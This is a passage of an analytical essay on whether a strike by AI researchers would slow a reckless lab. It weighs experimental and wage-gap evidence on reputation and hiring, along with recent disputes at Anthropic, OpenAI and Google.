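A researcher at a lab that continues its work can always make the excuse that the lab would just hire someone else. In Schneider and colleagues' second experiment, with 354 people, this excuse was true. Each market had four jobs, and simulated workers took any that people would not do for less than 15 francs, so refusing a job could not reduce the number of jobs done.

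In the harmful version, the worker sent Americans a false statement playing down gun deaths among minors and moved money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun controls. Workers could give up 0.20 francs in pay to move a smaller amount. The simulated workers never did, so anyone who cared only about the result had a reason to take the job and reduce the harm.

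Many people with stronger moral concerns still stayed out of the bidding. As a group, they bid 79 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the less concerned, who got the job 21.5 percentage points more often. In the last five rounds, the harmful job paid about 1.6 times as much as a matching job that moved money towards the gun-safety charity. One participant gave up substantial earnings and left the session, knowing that leaving would not change the donations.

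The excuse therefore did not remove people's reluctance, but the more concerned participants still bid about four times out of five. In the first experiment, where refusing could prevent some harm, they bid only about three times out of five. The excuse may explain part of that difference, but the two experiments also differed in task and pay.

This makes premise 2, that more worried researchers are more willing to refuse, somewhat more plausible even for researchers who expect the lab to replace them. But these refusals don't necessarily slow a lab down. In the second experiment, all the work got done with no loss of speed, and the refusals changed only who did it.

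Who did the work also mattered, because when workers could pay to reduce the harm, or to increase the good in the charitable version, the more concerned did so 40 per cent of the time and the less concerned 16 per cent. To the surprise of Schneider and colleagues, people hired for the harmful job reduced harm about 34 per cent of the time, while people hired for the charitable job added to the good only about 17 per cent of the time. Higher pay may have made the sacrifice easier, since the gap shrinks to about 10 points and is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for wages. Some workers may also have been making up for having taken the harmful job. A lab with a bad name might therefore have staff who behave better than its recruitment would suggest, though this reading is tentative.

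### What people give up to work for a better employer

A good reputation may save an employer money, just as a bad one costs it money. *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026) uses records covering Sweden's whole private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. Its main analysis covers men, because Swedish military enlistment tests measured men's abilities. The researchers asked 300 people online to rate 95 economic sectors for environmental sustainability, and compared the pay of similar workers in the same occupation.

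Workers in the most sustainable fifth of sectors earned about 8 per cent less, and the gap was between 5 and 10 per cent in most other versions of the analysis. These workers were better educated and scored higher on ability tests, so the sustainable sectors got more able people for less money. Neither shorter hours nor faster promotion explained the gap. Within industries, the firms with the best environmental ratings paid about 4 per cent less than their competitors, and firms paid more in years when bad news damaged their reputation.

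Mostly young people, not all of them Swedish, gave the ratings four years after the wage records end. The results also differ from those in Zurich, where people did not accept lower pay for the charitable job than for a neutral one. Part of the Swedish wage gap may come from higher pay in dirty sectors rather than lower pay in clean ones. If the Zurich result is the better guide, an AI lab gains little in recruitment by being admirable and mainly has to avoid looking disreputable.

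Job-seekers in Brazil also cared about a company's conduct. For *Polarizing Corporations* (2024), Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues worked with a large recruitment website and asked 1,206 people to rate 20 invented job adverts each. The website promised to use the ratings to find them real vacancies, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. Some adverts mentioned good environmental, social or governance (ESG) practices, and the researchers varied this independently of pay and the adverts' other details. Mentioning these practices raised interest as much as an extra 426 reais a month, about 10 per cent of the respondents' average wage.

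Workers varied widely around this average. In a model that Colonnelli and colleagues built from these results, skilled workers valued ESG about as much as a 16 per cent pay rise, and unskilled workers about as much as a 1.4 per cent rise. AI researchers are very skilled, so this seems to favour the reply. But a lab's caution is closer to governance than to emissions or recycling. In the adverts, governance covered matters such as lobbying, bribery and whistleblowing, and mentions of good governance had no clear effect on the average job-seeker. However, Rauter (2025), in *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?*, reports that the highly educated cared about governance more than others did.

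Rauter, who worked on the Brazilian study, also compared ESG with 17 other benefits, such as pensions and training. People disagreed about ESG more than about any of the others, and their views on it varied with education, race and politics. A company's values can therefore greatly change what kind of people it attracts, while offering a pension does little because almost everyone likes one.

### Higher costs and less troubled staff

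Schneider and colleagues describe these effects with a simple formula. A worker takes a job if the wage, minus the effort and minus θ × m, is at least as good as the alternative, where m is how immoral the job seems to people in general and θ is how much the worker minds doing immoral work. An employer whose jobs seem more immoral has to pay more, and the people it fails to hire are those who mind immoral work the most.

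Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab needs seven researchers and has ten candidates who would each work at a respectable lab for $500,000. The lab pays everyone it hires the same. Among the candidates who object to the lab's reputation, each wants $20,000 more than the one before.

| Candidates who do not mind at all | Extra pay per person to fill seven posts | Candidates who stay away |
|---|---|---|
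| 1 | $120,000 (24%) | the 3 who mind most |
| 5 | $40,000 (8%) | the 3 who mind most |
| 7 | nothing | the 3 who mind most |

The lab loses the same three people each time, but it has to pay extra only if it must hire some people who mind working there. If enough good candidates are indifferent, it gets a less worried staff at no extra cost. A lab that negotiates pay with each person can also limit the cost by paying extra only to those who insist on it. In the first row, this would halve the total cost.

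The same studies support both the reply and the composition effect, but not equally. An employer's costs depend on the last person it needs to hire, while the makeup of its staff depends on everyone who stays away. The reply is strongest if nearly all good researchers object to what the lab is doing, and nobody seems to know whether they do. Only 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's employees had signed Pacing the Frontier by the end of its first day, but many who did not sign may still dislike working for a reckless company.

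### What AI labs pay for researchers

Top researchers at AI labs already earn so much that a premium for reputation would be hard to detect. Lovely writes that they can get pay packages worth billions of dollars. Isolating the premium would require comparing the offers that different labs made to equally good researchers, but labs keep those offers private.

DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 gives an idea of how much reputation can be worth. According to Lovely, DeepMind's founders turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. They felt that Mark Zuckerberg did not share their ethical concerns, and he had refused to guarantee an independent ethics board. Google agreed to have one and promised never to let armed forces use DeepMind's technology.

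The ethics board met once, in 2015. Two years later DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google. Google responded by raising pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. It later dropped the military promise as well. A reputation for caution apparently saved Google a lot of money when it bought DeepMind, but it cost Google much less to keep the same people after it had disappointed them. The founders were selling a company, so ordinary researchers might respond differently.

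### After the Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI was willing to take its place. Two leading labs had publicly made opposite choices on a moral question, so this looks like a good test of the reply. But sound figures on how many users, employees or applicants either company gained or lost as a result are hard to find.

Revenue is a poor substitute, but it gives some idea of scale. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #163* that Anthropic's annual recurring revenue, its yearly income if current sales continued, was $9 billion at the start of 2026. It reached $19 billion at the end of February, around the Pentagon's deadline, and $30 billion by early April. In percentage terms, revenue grew at roughly the same rate before and after the end of February, a little under 50 per cent a month, so these figures do not show that customers rewarded Anthropic for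 refusing. They also do not show that it lost business overall.

OpenAI showed no obvious sign of struggling to hire either. In late March, about a month after Anthropic's refusal, Zvi noted in *AI #161 Part 1* that OpenAI planned to double its workforce and was still recruiting people from Meta. But the plan doesn't show that OpenAI succeeded in hiring, and the company may have had to pay more or accept weaker candidates.

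Krueger and colleagues also cite research by Conway and Boxell (2026), who found that people buy more from companies that share their views on controversial social issues and less from companies that do not. A lab that kept working through a refusal might lose customers who wanted a pause and win others who thought the strikers were wrong. It could also win business from the cautious labs by having a newer model to sell.

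The Trump administration penalized Anthropic, the cautious company, by labelling it a supply-chain risk, a label Lovely says the administration had previously given only to companies tied to hostile governments. Relations later improved, in part because the government wanted Anthropic's Mythos model for its hacking abilities. A lab whose researchers had stopped work would find it harder to build such a capable model and regain goodwill that way. Another administration might reward caution, and the politics of AI has shifted since the Hugging Face attack.

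### Whether companies give way to keep their staff

On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Wiblin argues that AI companies are afraid their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. He thinks outside critics and objecting employees have achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort. But he says many people in these companies want to do the right thing, so a company that changes course may have been persuaded rather than frightened.

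80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) lists Wiblin's three cases from that month as Anthropic's draft AI bill, the firings at OpenAI and "fresh clauses gagging staff" at Google. After heavy criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the bill that would override state laws, though Wiblin says the changes it has described would still not let states halt dangerous training. OpenAI defended its firings.

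The Google case has the clearest sequence of events. Some British staff had contracts that banned them for life from criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that the researcher Andreas Kirsch formally complained about the clause in September, without result. On 21 October, after leaving Google, he posted it online, and Sofia Liguori described it to the BBC the same day. Dozens of staff joined an internal discussion, and some posted a "1984" emoji. On 30 October an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. By 3 November Google had also removed the lifetime restriction from contracts for new hires.

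Google backed down nine days after the clause became public, after apparently doing nothing about a private complaint for weeks. It changed the written terms only for future hires, which fits Wiblin's idea that it was worried about hiring. But press coverage could explain the change just as well, as could British law, which already voided the clause where it would have stopped staff from reporting certain kinds of danger or wrongdoing. Google said only that it had changed the new contracts "recently", so it may have done so before the protest.

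OpenAI similarly backed down over its non-disparagement agreements in 2024. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had removed the provision from its recent exit documents, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

Both concessions were small. Google and OpenAI went ahead with military contracts, which were worth far more to them than a gagging clause, despite staff opposition. The main exception is Google's decision not to renew Project Maven in 2019. The claim that labs listen because they fear losing staff therefore has some support on small matters, but a pause in capability work would be among the largest concessions staff could ask for.

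### How large and how quick the penalty would be

By a rough calculation, a wage penalty might matter little to a leading lab. Anthropic had about 5,600 people on LinkedIn in July. If each cost $1 million a year, which is an invented figure, and a bad reputation raised that by 10 per cent, as the wage studies might suggest, the lab would pay about $560 million more a year. That is under 2 per cent of the $30 billion annual revenue Anthropic had reached by April. The increase would still matter to a lab that spends nearly all its revenue on chips, and it would matter more to a lab with much lower sales.

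Losing people would hurt a lab more than paying them extra, but lost hires add up slowly. In the two-lab example, suppose that B, the careless lab, planned to add 200 researchers to its 1,000 steadily over the year, and that a tenth of those hires turned it down because of its reputation. Under the square-root rule, B would lose less than two days of progress that year, compared with the 1.3 months that A, the cautious lab, loses when 200 of its staff refuse.

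For reputation to cancel the relative-speed effect in that example, B would have to lose 150 researchers at the start of the year, on top of the 50 who refuse. Only 50 of B's remaining researchers are worried, so at least 100 of those who quit would have to be people who were not worried before. An ordinary loss of reputation seems unlikely to make them quit, but they could do so if a mass walkout elsewhere changed their minds, or if the 50 refusers included colleagues they could not work without.

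The wage studies give little evidence about how quickly a bad reputation raises pay. Krueger and colleagues find that pay rises in the same year as bad news, but a model typically holds first place for only about seven weeks. A lab could take the lead, win customers and use the revenue to cover any extra pay its reputation required. The wage penalty would matter more in a refusal that lasted several years, or if researchers expected it and left early.

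### Which labs would pay most

A lab that has promised to be careful may have more to lose than one that never did. Wiblin says he was disappointed by Anthropic's draft bill because the company presents itself as the good guys. Coxon's resignation drew enormous attention, perhaps partly because he was leaving a company with that image. This is only an impression, since nobody has compared how much the same misconduct would hurt Anthropic and xAI. Coxon also accused the whole industry, and Google and OpenAI have faced their own protests, but they had made promises too, including DeepMind's pledge on autonomous weapons and OpenAI's commitment of computing power to safety.

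Another reason to expect this is that worried researchers may already avoid careless labs, which would leave those labs with fewer worried staff to lose. If the same scandal drove away one in ten of the worried staff at each invented lab, A would lose 40 people and B would lose 10.

A bad reputation can make hiring harder for careless companies too. Schneider and colleagues note that some tobacco firms warn their shareholders that their image makes recruitment harder. A careless AI lab may likewise already be paying extra for staff. Carrying on during a refusal would add to that cost only if people came to think worse of the lab than they do now. That is less likely if the lab never promised to stop, because many people will have expected it to carry on.

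The reply is therefore more convincing about a cautious lab whose managers try to override their own staff. They could lose the trust that lets them recruit worried researchers, perhaps at lower salaries. This gives them a reason to respect a refusal, but doing so would slow the cautious lab. The objection is about the rival that keeps going, which would probably lose less.

A large refusal might still lead people to see capability work at any lab more as they see making cigarettes. In the formula, m would rise for every lab, and researchers who had minded only slightly might start to turn jobs down. Researchers with a θ of zero would be unaffected however high m rose. The careless lab would have to pay more unless there were enough of these researchers to fill its posts, and either way they would make up a larger share of its staff.
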